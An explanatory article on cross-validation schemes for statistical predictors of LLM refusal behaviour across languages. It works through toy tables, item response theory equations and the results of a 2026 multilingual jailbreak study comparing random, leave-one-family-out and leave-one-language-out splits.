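# Cross-validation regimes for predicting LLM safety outcomes: leave-one-family-out, leave-one-language-out and random splits

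## The table of responses and the ways to hide part of it

A safety predictor is a statistical model that estimates whether a given large language model (LLM) will refuse a given harmful prompt in a given language. Researchers build these predictors from records of past tests and judge them by cross-validation, which means hiding some of the recorded responses, fitting the predictor on the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden responses. Hiding a random fifth of the responses tests how well the predictor fills gaps among models and languages it has already seen. Hiding every response from one developer's models, or every response in one language, tests how well it predicts responses for a developer or language it has not seen. A predictor can look excellent on one of these tests and mediocre on another, and the ranking of rival predictors can change too.

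The data form a table whose three axes are models, prompts and languages. Each entry records whether a model responded safely, usually by refusing, or unsafely, by giving the help that the prompt requested. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) filled such a table for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using 61 model configurations, 315 harmful prompts and 10 languages. A model configuration is a model run with particular sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The team collected ten responses for each of the 192,150 combinations, or cells, about 1.9 million in all. Researchers who measure capabilities assemble tables of the same shape. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses one with over 568,000 responses from about a hundred language models to translated maths and general-knowledge questions.

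Filling a table like this is expensive. To add one configuration to the table of Zhang and colleagues, someone has to generate 31,500 responses (315 prompts, 10 languages, 10 repeats) and have a second AI model grade each one. With four sampling settings per model, a new model requires 126,000 graded responses. The team chose ten repeats as a balance between validity and cost, and left out open-source models because it could not afford them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, likewise judged it impractical to run every possible capability experiment on each new set of models. With a decent predictor, a tester could run part of the table and infer the rest, or decide where to run the next thousand queries. The predictor would also give an early hint about results in a language nobody has tested yet.

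### A table small enough to read

In this example, two developers have two models each. A model family is all the models from one developer line, such as GPT or Grok. Models A1 and A2 belong to family A, and models B1 and B2 belong to family B. Each model receives three prompts, once in each of three languages, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. The entries below are invented. S means a safe response, U means an unsafe one, and the numbers in the heading are the prompts.

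| Model | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 | Thai 1 | Thai 2 | Thai 3 | Swahili 1 | Swahili 2 | Swahili 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | S | S | S | S | S | U | S | U | U |
| A2 | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | U |
| B1 | S | U | U | S | U | S | S | U | U |
| B2 | S | S | U | S | U | S | S | S | U |

Suppose a tester hides the cell for A1 on prompt 2 in Swahili and tries to predict it. The crudest method is a rate predictor, which uses the average refusal rate of some group of visible cells. Two of the other three models responded safely to prompt 2 in Swahili, so the rate for that prompt and language gives a prediction of 0.67. A1 responded safely in six of its eight other cells, so the rate for that model gives 0.75.

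Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models from educational testing, combines both kinds of evidence. It explains each response by the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question. In the simplest version,

P(safe) = σ(θ − β), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The ability θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and the difficulty β is how hard the prompt is to answer safely. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predicted probability of a safe response is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and 0.88 when ability exceeds difficulty by 2.

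A1 responded unsafely, although both rates made a safe response look more likely. A single miss is weak evidence, so judging a predictor requires many hidden cells and a way to score them together.

### Scoring the guesses

In cross-validation, the analyst hides one part of the table, fits the predictor on the rest, and scores it on the hidden part, then repeats this with a different part until every cell has been hidden once. Each round is called a fold. When cells are hidden at random, the analyst can choose the number of folds for convenience. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reports that the usual suggestion is five to ten. When the analyst hides whole groups, the paper advises making each group its own fold, so that as much data as possible remains for fitting.

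The most common metric in this field is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of safe responses that score above a cut-off against the share of unsafe responses that do, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsafe one.

Suppose a fold hides seven cells, four safe and three unsafe. The predictor gives the safe cells scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and the unsafe cells 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30. There are twelve pairs of one safe and one unsafe cell. The safe cells at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all three unsafe cells, which gives six correctly ranked pairs. Those at 0.70 and 0.55 each score higher than every unsafe cell except the one at 0.80, which gives four more. The predictor ranks ten of the twelve pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83.

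Ties count as half a win, so a predictor that gives every hidden cell the same score gets exactly 0.5, the same as coin-flipping, even if that score is a very good estimate of the overall refusal rate.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven predictions leaves the AUC at 0.83 but lowers the average prediction from 0.66 to 0.33, while 57 percent of the cells are safe. The halving destroys calibration. When predictions are calibrated, about 80 percent of the responses with a predicted chance of about 0.8 turn out safe, and likewise at every other level. Analysts check calibration by sorting the predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate. A good AUC is enough for a tester who only wants to know which cells to examine first, but reporting an expected jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe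 response, also requires good calibration.

### Which cells each scheme hides

A random split hides a random share of the observations, here 20 percent, or about seven cells of the toy table. Each model has nine cells and each language has twelve, so every model and every language keeps some visible cells. Only about one draw in 190 hides all four models' responses to any one prompt in one language. If A1's response to prompt 2 in Swahili is hidden, the fitting data will normally still contain most of A1's other responses and two or three of the other models' responses to the same prompt in Swahili.

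In real tables, a cell may hold several repeated responses. If each cell has ten repeats and the analyst holds out a fifth of all responses at random, then on average eight of the ten stay in the fitting data, so the predictor has already been fitted to the same model's answers to the same prompt in the same language. Holding out whole cells avoids this overlap. Both procedures are called random splits.

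Leave-one-family-out (LOFO) hides every response from one model family, and the analyst repeats this for each family. Hiding family A removes 18 of the 36 cells, including every response from A1 and A2. The fitting data still contain the responses of B1 and B2 to prompt 2 in Swahili, one unsafe and one safe, so the analyst can still estimate a rate of 0.5 for that prompt and language. But the fitting data contain no evidence of how safe family A is in general. In the toy table, 14 of family A's 18 responses are safe, against 10 of 18 for family B, so a predictor that starts from family B's average will generally give probabilities of a safe response that are too low. It may still put family A's cells in roughly the right order, in which case the AUC will not show the problem.

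Leave-one-language-out (LOLO) hides every response in one language and repeats this for each language. Hiding Swahili removes 12 cells. A1's six responses in English and Thai remain, five of them safe, and so do all eight responses to prompt 2 in those two languages. The fitting data can't show whether Swahili is harder in general, or whether a particular prompt does especially badly in Swahili. For example, prompts 2 and 3 each draw five safe responses out of eight in English and Thai. In Swahili, prompt 2 draws two safe responses out of four and prompt 3 draws none, a difference that the English and Thai counts don't predict.

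Researchers can measure how much a question's results in one language reveal about its results in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares fitted IRT parameters across translated versions of the same benchmarks. Difficulty agreed across languages better than discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The instability was also concentrated in particular questions rather than spread across a whole language. This is encouraging for leave-one-language-out prediction, since a prompt's difficulty is most of what a predictor can transfer to an unseen language. But the benchmarks tested maths and knowledge, and a refusal may well depend on wording in ways that a maths answer does not.

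Zhang and colleagues used these three schemes to test whether one can estimate ability for an unseen family (LOFO), extrapolate to an unseen language (LOLO), and predict the missing cells of the table (random split).

Two other ways of hiding cells matter later in the argument. One is to split at random over whole models, which in the toy table means hiding the nine cells of A1 and leaving everything else, including A2. This can be less strict than LOFO, even though the predictor has seen nothing from the hidden model. A2 comes from the same developer, and if siblings behave alike, the predictor can learn from A2's record much of what it would have learned from A1's. The leak can be larger in a table of model configurations, where hiding one configuration at random may leave the same model at three other sampling settings in the fitting data.

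Comparing leave-one-model-out with LOFO on the same table shows whether a model's siblings matter to the prediction. Roberts and colleagues made a similar comparison when they modelled the habitat choices of 43 female elk in Alberta, tracked by satellite. When they split the position records at random, the model's performance looked outstanding. When they held out whole animals, performance dropped notably and varied much more from fold to fold. It dropped no further when they held out groups of elk whose home ranges did not overlap with those of elk in other folds, which is the analogue of holding out a family. Elk that shared ground behaved no more alike than any two elk. The same can't be assumed of language models, because one developer's models are likely to share training data and safety methods.

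The other variant hides a family and a language together, which can be done in two ways. The milder way hides only the overlap, here the six cells of family A in Swahili. The predictor still trains on family A in English and Thai and on family B in Swahili. Ye and colleagues built a split of this kind from 56,143 records of language models on BIG-bench, a large collection of capability tasks, by hiding the results of certain model families on certain tasks. They designed it for the case where researchers run a new family on some tasks and want to predict its results on the others. Their best predictor explained more than 95 percent of the variance in performance under a random split and 86 percent under this one. The models in that study are now old, but the design is still useful.

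The harsher way hides all of family A and all of Swahili, 24 cells in total, and scores the predictor on the six cells that belong to both. The predictor is fitted on the other twelve, which are family B's responses in English and Thai. For A1 on prompt 2 in Swahili, the only direct evidence left is that one of family B's four responses to prompt 2 in those two languages was safe. Someone forecasting a new developer's model in a language that nobody has tested is in the same situation.

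| Scheme | Cells hidden | Cells scored | What the fitting data still contain about A1 on prompt 2 in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | about 7 | about 7 | Most of A1's other responses; usually two or three other models on the same prompt in Swahili |
| Leave one model out | 9 | 9 | A2, B1 and B2 on the same prompt in Swahili; nothing from A1 |
| LOFO | 18 | 18 | B1 and B2 on the same prompt in Swahili; nothing from family A |
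| LOLO | 12 | 12 | A1 in English and Thai; all four models on the same prompt in those languages |
| Family and language, overlap only | 6 | 6 | A1 in English and Thai; B1 and B2 on the same prompt in Swahili |
| Family and language, both absent | 24 | 6 | B1 and B2 on the same prompt in English and Thai |

None of the six schemes hides entire prompts, but an analyst can do that too, and test designers often do. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) holds out entire practice questions for the Duolingo English Test in its evaluation and predicts their difficulty and discrimination from features of the questions. A safety predictor would need similar inputs, such as features of the prompt's text, to rank prompts that no model has yet answered.

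### What each scheme estimates

Statisticians treat the schemes as ways to estimate different quantities, not as easier and harder versions of the same test.

Psychometrics, the science of measuring people with tests, already makes this distinction. *Model selection methods for item response models* (Stenhaug, 2021) separates two predictive tasks. In "missing responses prediction", the statistician predicts missing entries for people and questions that are already in the data. In "missing persons prediction", the statistician predicts all the answers of a person who is not in the data. "New data" is ambiguous between the two because each response belongs to both a person and a question, so it could mean a new entry in an existing row and column or a whole new row. If language models take the place of people, a random split estimates error on missing responses. LOFO estimates error on missing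 persons, and is stricter because the other models in the same family are missing too.

Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, give the mathematics. Their terms are conditional and marginal likelihood, where a likelihood is the probability that a statistical model assigns to the data. The conditional version takes the test-taker's own ability as given, or rather as estimated from that test-taker's other answers. The marginal version averages over all the abilities that a test-taker might have. For a language model and a prompt whose difficulty β is already settled, the two predictions are:

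known model: P(safe) = ∫ σ(θ − β) · p(θ | this model's own responses) dθ

new model: P(safe) = ∫ σ(θ − β) · p(θ | the spread of abilities among other models) dθ

Only the second factor differs between known and new models. For a known model, it is a narrow curve around the ability estimated from the data. For a new model, it is as wide as the distribution of ability across the whole population, and the existing data help only to estimate that distribution.

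Suppose half of all models have an ability of 2 and half have an ability of −1, and a prompt has a difficulty of 0. The probability of a safe response is σ(2) = 0.88 for a known model in the safer group and σ(−1) = 0.27 for a known model in the other. For a new model, the best available prediction is the average, 0.57. A better fitting method can't improve on that, because there is no information about which group the new model belongs to.

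A new model's responses are also correlated with one another. In the same example, the chance that it responds safely to two such prompts is the average of 0.88² and 0.27², which is 0.42, whereas treating the two responses as independent would give only 0.57², or 0.33. For this reason, Merkle and colleagues treat all the responses from one new test-taker as a single data point. An AUC computed under LOFO instead scores the hidden cells one by one, so it does not reward a predictor for accounting for the fact that a model that fails once will probably fail again.

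They also show that the choice matters in practice. They took nine versions of a statistical model for the aptitude-test scores of 295 Dutch students and ranked them by the deviance information criterion, which estimates prediction error on new data from a single fit. Two of the nine ranked best for predicting the scores of new students but worst for predicting new scores from students already in the data. They also used data from 316 people who answered 24 questions about verbal aggression. Versions that left out a separate measure of each person's anger were clearly worse at predicting the answers of new people, but there was no clear difference between versions when predicting new answers from the same people. A plausible explanation is that people's own answers already reveal how angry they are, so the separate measure helps only with new people. For language models, the counterpart of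 the anger measure would be facts about a model available before any testing, such as who built it.

The reversal among the nine versions may come partly from the known-student criterion rather than from the change of target. That criterion had much more simulation noise, and its correction for overfitting relies on an approximation that Merkle and colleagues consider poor in this setting. The theoretical point does not depend on the reversal, since the two formulas above average over different things.

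LOFO falls between the two extremes, because the models are new but the prompts are old. Merkle and colleagues mention this case, in which new people complete the same items, and recommend averaging over the people while keeping the items fixed. For LOLO, one would instead average over languages and keep both models and prompts fixed. The predictor would then have to estimate how much languages vary, and in the toy table it would have to do so from two languages.

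Park and Marcotte (2012) proposed a similar scheme for methods that predict whether two proteins interact, in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*. A test pair can share both of its proteins with the training data, or one, or neither. All seven methods they tried performed significantly differently across these three classes. In randomly drawn test sets, over 99 percent of pairs had both proteins already in training. Among all possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2 percent did, while 49.2 percent had one protein in training and 31.6 percent had none. Random test sets therefore mostly measured performance on a minority of the cases that a biologist might care about. Park and Marcotte recommended reporting a separate score for each class. Pairs of unlike things, such as a protein and a drug, need four scores because either member may be new.

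A table of models, prompts and languages has eight classes of hidden cell, since each of the three may be familiar or new. A random split samples only the class in which all three are familiar. LOFO samples cells with a new model, LOLO samples cells with a new language, and the harsher double scheme samples cells with both. There are more than eight classes if new models are also divided by whether the fitting data includes other models from the same family.

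Which class matters depends on how the predictor will be used. In the table of Zhang and colleagues, 0.7 percent of the responses were invalid or missing, and a random split imitates such gaps fairly well if they occurred at random. Leaving one model out matches the situation of a safety team awaiting the next release from a developer it has already tested. If the developer is new to the table, LOFO is the closer match. LOLO is relevant to a company about to offer an existing chatbot in an untested language. More generally, Roberts and colleagues write that random cross-validation may give fair error estimates when the predictor will be used only on the individuals or groups it was trained on, but that predictions for new ones require hiding whole groups.

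Hiding a larger block can overstate the error for a user who only needs interpolation. Roberts and colleagues warn that a large block may remove an entire range of conditions from the fitting data, so that the score measures extrapolation. For example, a tester might have Swahili responses from A2, B1 and B2 and want to predict A1's. A LOLO score would measure the error of a predictor fitted without any Swahili. Because the tester's predictor can be fitted to the Swahili responses from the other three, a tester who relied on the LOLO score would probably trust it too little.

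## A study that compared all three schemes on multilingual jailbreak prompts

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford wanted to explain why models give unsafe answers more often in some languages than in others. A jailbreak success rate of 10 percent in Javanese could come from an unsafe model, a hard set of prompts, a weakness that all models share in Javanese, or a few bad translations, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The team therefore built an item response theory (IRT) model with separate terms for the safety of the model, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language, and problems specific to one prompt in one language. As a secondary check that these terms are informative, the team compared the IRT model with simpler predictors under a random split, leave-one-family-out (LOFO) and leave-one-language-out (LOLO).

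### Prompts and translations

The prompts come from MultiJail, a dataset that Deng, Zhang and colleagues published in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They took 15 English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's models, keeping only the first sentence of each conversation. Native speakers then translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, chosen for how much web text each one has. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use to train models. Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up between 0.1 and 1 percent, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1 percent.

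The opening sentence of a conversation can be harmless when read on its own. For example, one MultiJail prompt asks how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 prompts from benign to adversarial, and it placed 45 in the two most benign grades. A helpful answer to one of these may still count as a jailbreak.

The translations have flaws too. Deng and colleagues had a second group of native speakers check a sample and aimed for a pass rate above 97 percent. For the 2026 study, native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems. One Bengali translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm one up. Every model receives the same faulty prompt, so a predictor can learn the error's effect from other models' answers if the fitting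 data include some answers in that language.

### Five developers, sixteen models

The 61 configurations come from 16 base models, mostly the cheaper ones in each developer's line, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team ran most of them at four sampling settings, with temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, but used only two settings for one of the two Claude models and three for the other.

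| Model family | Base models | Configurations | Configurations left for fitting when LOFO hides the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 6 | 24 | 37 |
| Grok (xAI) | 4 | 16 | 45 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 3 | 12 | 49 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2 | 5 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 57 |

Gemini and Grok together supply two thirds of the rows. LOFO has only five folds of very uneven size. One holds out 39 percent of the data and another less than 7 percent.

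The 61 rows also include multiple configurations of the same models, which gave similar results, so for questions about how models differ, the sample is closer to 16 than to 61. Changing the temperature moved no model's jailbreak success rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. Fitted abilities differed by 0.04 on average between two configurations of the same model, compared with 0.47 between configurations of different models whose jailbreak success rates were within a percentage point of each other. When the team refitted its IRT model with one configuration per base model, the ability rankings hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.993, where 1 means an identical order).

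### The judge

GPT-5.2 graded each response 5 for a clear refusal, 3 for a refusal that leaked some useful detail, 1 for directly usable step-by-step help, and 0 for an irrelevant or incoherent answer. The team then reduced the grades to safe and unsafe. This probably lost little information, since most grades were 1 or 5, and ability estimates from an IRT model fitted to the full scale correlated at 0.95 with those from a simple safe-or-unsafe model.

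Two people checked GPT-5.2's judgments of 300 responses, 30 in each language. They agreed with it on whether a response was safe in 93.2 and 96.6 percent of cases. When most responses are safe, even a judge that always answered "safe" would agree with people most of the time. The team therefore also reports kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The kappa values were 0.80 and 0.83. Native speakers confirmed the agreement only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. In most other languages, the human evaluators read Google translations of the responses, which may hide the subtleties that an AI judge gets wrong.

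Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet regraded 9,450 responses from three configurations and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.2 and 94.0 percent of them, respectively. Under GPT-5.2's grading, the jailbreak success rate was about 2.8 percent for DeepSeek, 6.5 percent for GPT-4o mini and 28 percent for a Grok 4.1 model at the highest temperature. Under Claude's grading, the rate rose to almost 33 percent for Grok and almost 10 percent for GPT-4o mini, but the order of the three configurations did not change.

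Government AI safety institutes and similar offices from several countries ran into the same problem when they tested two open-weight models in ten languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) conclude that an AI judge shows promise as a baseline but still needs human oversight, especially when a response contains mixed signals. In Malay, Telugu and Swahili, among other languages, the tested models sometimes began with a warning but then gave partial harmful instructions. Such an answer would fall near the middle of GPT-5.2's scale, where a small difference in strictness can change the verdict.

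The study scores predictors against the verdicts of its judge, GPT-5.2, which it treats as the true answers. If GPT-5.2 consistently misjudges the answers to some prompt in Javanese, a predictor that has learned this error will score better than one that has not.

### Building the equation

The simplest IRT model, P(safe) = σ(θ − β), treats all prompts as equally informative. In practice some prompts split safe models from unsafe ones cleanly, while others draw a scattering of failures from both. The usual remedy is a second parameter for each prompt. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use this two-parameter model on six English-language safety benchmarks:

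P(safe) = σ(α(θ − β)).

The discrimination α sets how steeply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. On a prompt with difficulty β = 0.2 and α = 2, a model with ability 1.3 has a probability of σ(2 × 1.1) = 0.90, and a less safe model with ability 0.2 has 0.50. If α = 0.5, the safer model has only 0.63 and the other still has 0.50, so the two differ little on this prompt.

Ability can also separate models whose plain safety scores are similar. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the model to answers from 77 language models on 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, the source of most of MultiJail. Sixty-seven of the language models scored above 95 percent, but their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The spread at the top calls for some caution, because a language model that scored 99.9 percent failed on only one of the 1,000 prompts.

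The two-parameter model does not account for language. Zhang and colleagues add three terms, and a Swahili version of the prompt above illustrates each one. The safer model had a probability of 0.90 in English.

The first new term, γ, is the difficulty a language adds for all models and prompts. If γ is 0.3 for Swahili, the total difficulty is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the probability falls to σ(2 × 0.8) = 0.83.

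But a language's difficulty varies between models. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that the version of ChatGPT they tested gave unsafe answers to 0.63 percent of the English prompts and 28.25 percent of the Bengali ones. In the 2026 data, however, English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. A single γ per language would get the direction of the language effect wrong for these, so the second new term, δ, adjusts a model's ability in one language. If δ = −0.3 for this model in Swahili, its ability in Swahili is 1.0 and the probability becomes σ(2 × 0.5) = 0.73.

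The third is the cross-lingual gap τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. If this prompt has τ = 0.5 in Swahili, its difficulty there is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. Ability and difficulty are now equal, and the probability is σ(0) = 0.50. The full equation, for model configuration j, prompt i and language L, is

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

The values in this example are invented but plausible. Zhang and colleagues report an average ability of 1.30, an average δ of −0.26 and a median size of 0.46 for τ. Discrimination averages 2.72 and ranges from 0.27 to 8.11. Letting discrimination vary clearly improved the fit, even after a penalty for the 315 extra parameters, although the abilities estimated with varying and fixed discrimination correlate at 0.977.

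A large τ does not mean that most models fail. The mistranslated hot-wiring prompt has a τ of 8.2 in Bengali, one of the largest values in the study, but models still responded safely to it 43 percent of the time. The prompt must have been extremely easy to refuse in English, and τ measures how far the Bengali version departs from that.

The terms are estimated from very different numbers of responses. The estimate of a configuration's θ uses all 31,500 of its responses, and the estimate of its δ in any one language uses 3,150. A prompt's α and β are estimated from 6,100 responses, but a single τ is estimated from only 610, ten from each configuration. Even so, when the team split the responses in half and estimated τ from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.904, so most of the variation in the τ estimates is not random noise from sampling responses.

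Some of it may still come from how the responses were judged. The three AI judges disagreed about whether a response was safe for 17.7 percent of responses in the 100 prompt-language pairs with the largest τ, compared with 9.8 percent in the other pairs.

### Keeping the terms apart

The equation has so many terms that different sets of values can give identical predictions, and more data can't determine which set is right. For example, adding 1 to the general difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 1 from the τ of every Swahili prompt leaves each prompt's total difficulty unchanged. Zhang and colleagues deal with this in three ways.

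English is the reference language, so γ, δ and τ are all zero for English, and the equation reduces to the two-parameter model. For every other language, these terms measure the departure from English. Choosing a different reference changes the values of τ. When the team tried each of the other nine languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest gaps overlapped by 0.38 on average between any two references (shared pairs divided by all pairs on either list), far above the 0.018 expected by chance but well short of full agreement. The ranking of models varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

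The team fixes τ at zero in every language for 40 anchor prompts, so if models do worse on these prompts in Swahili than in English, γ or δ must account for the difference. This leaves 275 prompts in nine languages, or 2,475 gaps to estimate, about twice as many as all the other terms together.

Choosing the anchors is difficult because comparing prompts across languages requires a common scale, and building that scale requires knowing which prompts behave alike. Standard methods select prompts that show no gap in any language, but they identified none here. For each prompt and language, the team instead calculated Lord's chi-squared, which measures how far a prompt's fitted parameters differ between two groups. It then averaged the statistic over languages and picked its anchors from the prompts that looked most stable.

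The team tested the method on simulated tables for which it knew the right answer. When half of the prompts had gaps, split evenly between positive and negative, only 4 percent of the chosen anchors had a gap, compared with 50 percent for a random choice. When all the gaps were in the same direction, 60 percent of the chosen anchors had one, which was worse than choosing at random. When the simulation copied the mixture of gaps in the real estimates, 27 percent had one. This last result is the most relevant but also the least independent, because the real estimates depend on the anchors being tested.

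A bad anchor harms the interpretation more than the predictions. It shifts difficulty between τ and γ, which matters a lot to someone asking why Swahili is hard. But when a prompt and language are both in the fitting data, the prediction depends only on the sum of τ and γ. The anchors themselves are the exception, because the equation can't correct for any real gap they have.

The last device is a prior on τ, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data come in. The team uses a horseshoe prior, which has a tall spike at zero and long tails. It shrinks small gaps almost to zero but leaves a few very large ones in place, so τ is large only when the evidence is strong. A difficulty common to all prompts in a language then tends to end up in γ, the term meant to capture it. The correlation between a language's γ and its average τ was 0.081 with this prior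 and −0.191 with an ordinary bell-shaped one. The negative correlation is a sign that the two terms were partly offsetting each other.

A regression on language and type of harm explains only 8.2 percent of the variance in the remaining gaps. Knowing that a prompt is about weapons and is in Thai therefore helps little in predicting its τ.

### Seven predictors

Zhang and colleagues compared five rate predictors with two versions of this IRT model, the full model and one without τ. The version without τ keeps ability, difficulty, discrimination and the two general language terms, but in it each prompt has the same relative difficulty in every language.

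The rate predictors differ only in which responses they average. The table below shows each one applied to the hidden cell from the earlier toy example, which is model A1's response to prompt 2 in Swahili. The other 35 cells are visible.

| Rate predictor | What it averages | Prediction for the hidden toy cell |
|---|---|---|
| Global rate | All visible responses | 24 of 35 = 0.69 |
| Language rate | All responses in Swahili | 6 of 11 = 0.55 |
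| Model rate | All responses from A1 | 6 of 8 = 0.75 |
| Model-by-language rate | A1's responses in Swahili | 1 of 2 = 0.50 |
| Prompt-by-language rate | All models' responses to prompt 2 in Swahili | 2 of 3 = 0.67 |

The prompt-by-language rate deserves the most attention. It uses no information about the model being predicted, but it has a separate value for each of the 3,150 combinations of prompt and language, so it resembles the full IRT model without the parameters for model ability. None of the predictors averages a prompt's responses over all languages.

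### The results

Each entry below is the average AUC over the folds of one scheme. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Predictor | Random split | LOLO | LOFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRT | **0.939** | **0.875** | 0.834 |
| Prompt-by-language rate | 0.894 | 0.500 | **0.863** |
| IRT without τ | 0.887 | **0.875** | 0.807 |
| Model-by-language rate | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Model rate | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
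| Language rate | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Global rate | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The global rate gives every response the same score, so its AUC is 0.500 under every scheme. Yet always predicting "safe" would be right about nine times in ten, because at least 86 percent of responses in every harm category were safe.

Under a random split, which tests how well a method fills gaps in the data, the full IRT model has the highest AUC, at 0.939. The best of the rate predictors is the prompt-by-language rate, which looks up how other models answered the same prompt in the same language and reaches 0.894. Out of 1,000 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, the full model puts 61 in the wrong order and the rate puts 106. The 0.939 is an average over five folds, while the 0.940 in the study's abstract comes from pooling the predictions of all folds before calculating a single AUC. Without τ,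 the IRT model scores 0.887, slightly below the prompt-by-language rate, even though it has terms for ability, difficulty and language and was fitted to well over a million responses.

Hiding a language changes the ranking of the predictors. The two IRT models tie for first at 0.875, followed by the model rate at 0.701. The prompt-by-language rate drops from 0.894 to 0.500 because it has no responses in the hidden language to average. The 0.875 is an average across languages, with single-language scores ranging from 0.765 to 0.910.

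Under LOFO, the prompt-by-language rate scores highest at 0.863, misordering 137 pairs in 1,000. The full IRT model follows at 0.834, misordering 166. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this is the one setting where a baseline performs best, and attribute this to the lack of evidence about the hidden family's ability. The abstract mentions only the random-split and LOLO results, so someone who read no further could easily conclude that IRT is the better predictor in general. A safety team facing an unfamiliar developer would have done better with the prompt-by-language averages.

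Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because all seven predictors in a column are tested on the same hidden responses. Along a row, both the hidden responses and the fitting data change. With that caveat, the three leading predictors lose very different amounts compared with a random split. The full IRT model loses 0.064 under LOLO and 0.105 under LOFO, IRT without τ loses 0.012 and 0.080, and the prompt-by-language rate loses 0.394 and 0.031.

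The predictive value of the cross-lingual gaps τ, measured as the full model's AUC minus the AUC of IRT without τ, also depends on the scheme. The 2,475 τ values make up most of the model, and they lift it above the simple rate under one scheme. Under a random split, τ adds 0.052, with a similar gain in all five folds. Under LOFO, it adds 0.027 on average and improves the prediction for each of the five families. Under LOLO, it adds nothing, because there are no responses in the hidden language from which to estimate it.

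## Random splits: filling gaps among known models and languages

Suppose an analyst hides a random fifth of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected, including GPT-4o mini's answer to one prompt in Bengali at one temperature. The full IRT model predicts that answer from its estimates of ability, difficulty and the language terms. The table below counts the responses that help to estimate each term, first in the complete data and then, on average, in the remaining four fifths.

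| What the predictor needs to know | Term | Complete data | After hiding a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How safe this configuration is in general | θ | 31,500 | 25,200 |
| How its safety changes in Bengali | δ | 3,150 | 2,520 |
| How hard and how discriminating the prompt is | β, α | 6,100 | 4,880 |
| How hard Bengali is in general | γ | 192,150 | 153,720 |
| How this prompt departs from the usual pattern in Bengali | τ | 610 | 488 |

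A random split leaves about four fifths of the data for estimating each term, so the predictor has some data on every quantity it needs. The equation omits only how this configuration reacts to this prompt in Bengali beyond what its ability and the prompt's difficulty imply.

The hot-wiring prompt shows why the cross-lingual gap τ helps here. Models responded safely to the mistranslated Bengali version 43 percent of the time and to the better Chinese version 88 percent of the time. Without τ, an IRT model can separate the two versions only by the general differences between Bengali and Chinese, which are the same for all 315 prompts. Its estimate for this prompt is therefore a compromise that fits neither version well. With τ, the model can learn from other configurations' answers that the Bengali version draws many more unsafe responses.

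Without τ, the number of misordered pairs rises from 61 to 113 per 1,000. The prompt-by-language rate, which is based on how each prompt fares in each language and ignores which model is answering, misorders a similar number, 106. Information about the model and information about the prompt's behaviour in the language are therefore about equally useful, and a random split lets a predictor use both.

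Including τ also improves calibration. Under the random split, the full model's predicted probabilities closely follow the observed rates, whereas Zhang and colleagues found systematic errors in the version without it.

### Repeats and sibling settings

A random split may leave training data that is too close to the hidden response. The appendix of Zhang and colleagues describes the split as holding out "randomly sampled observations" to predict "missing response-matrix cells". An observation would normally mean one response, but a cell holds ten, so other responses from the same cell may remain in the training data.

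If the team held out individual responses, each of the nine other repeats in the same cell had an 80 percent chance of staying in the fitting data, so on average 7.2 would remain. The chance that all nine would be held out too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The fitting data would therefore virtually always contain other answers from the same model to the same prompt, in the same language and at the same temperature.

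If the team hid whole cells, the fitting data no longer contains those repeats, but it usually still contains the same base model at other temperatures. Most base models in the study have four temperature settings, so a hidden cell usually has three matching cells at other temperatures. On average, 2.4 of these stay in the fitting data, with 24 responses in total. All three are hidden less than 1 percent of the time.

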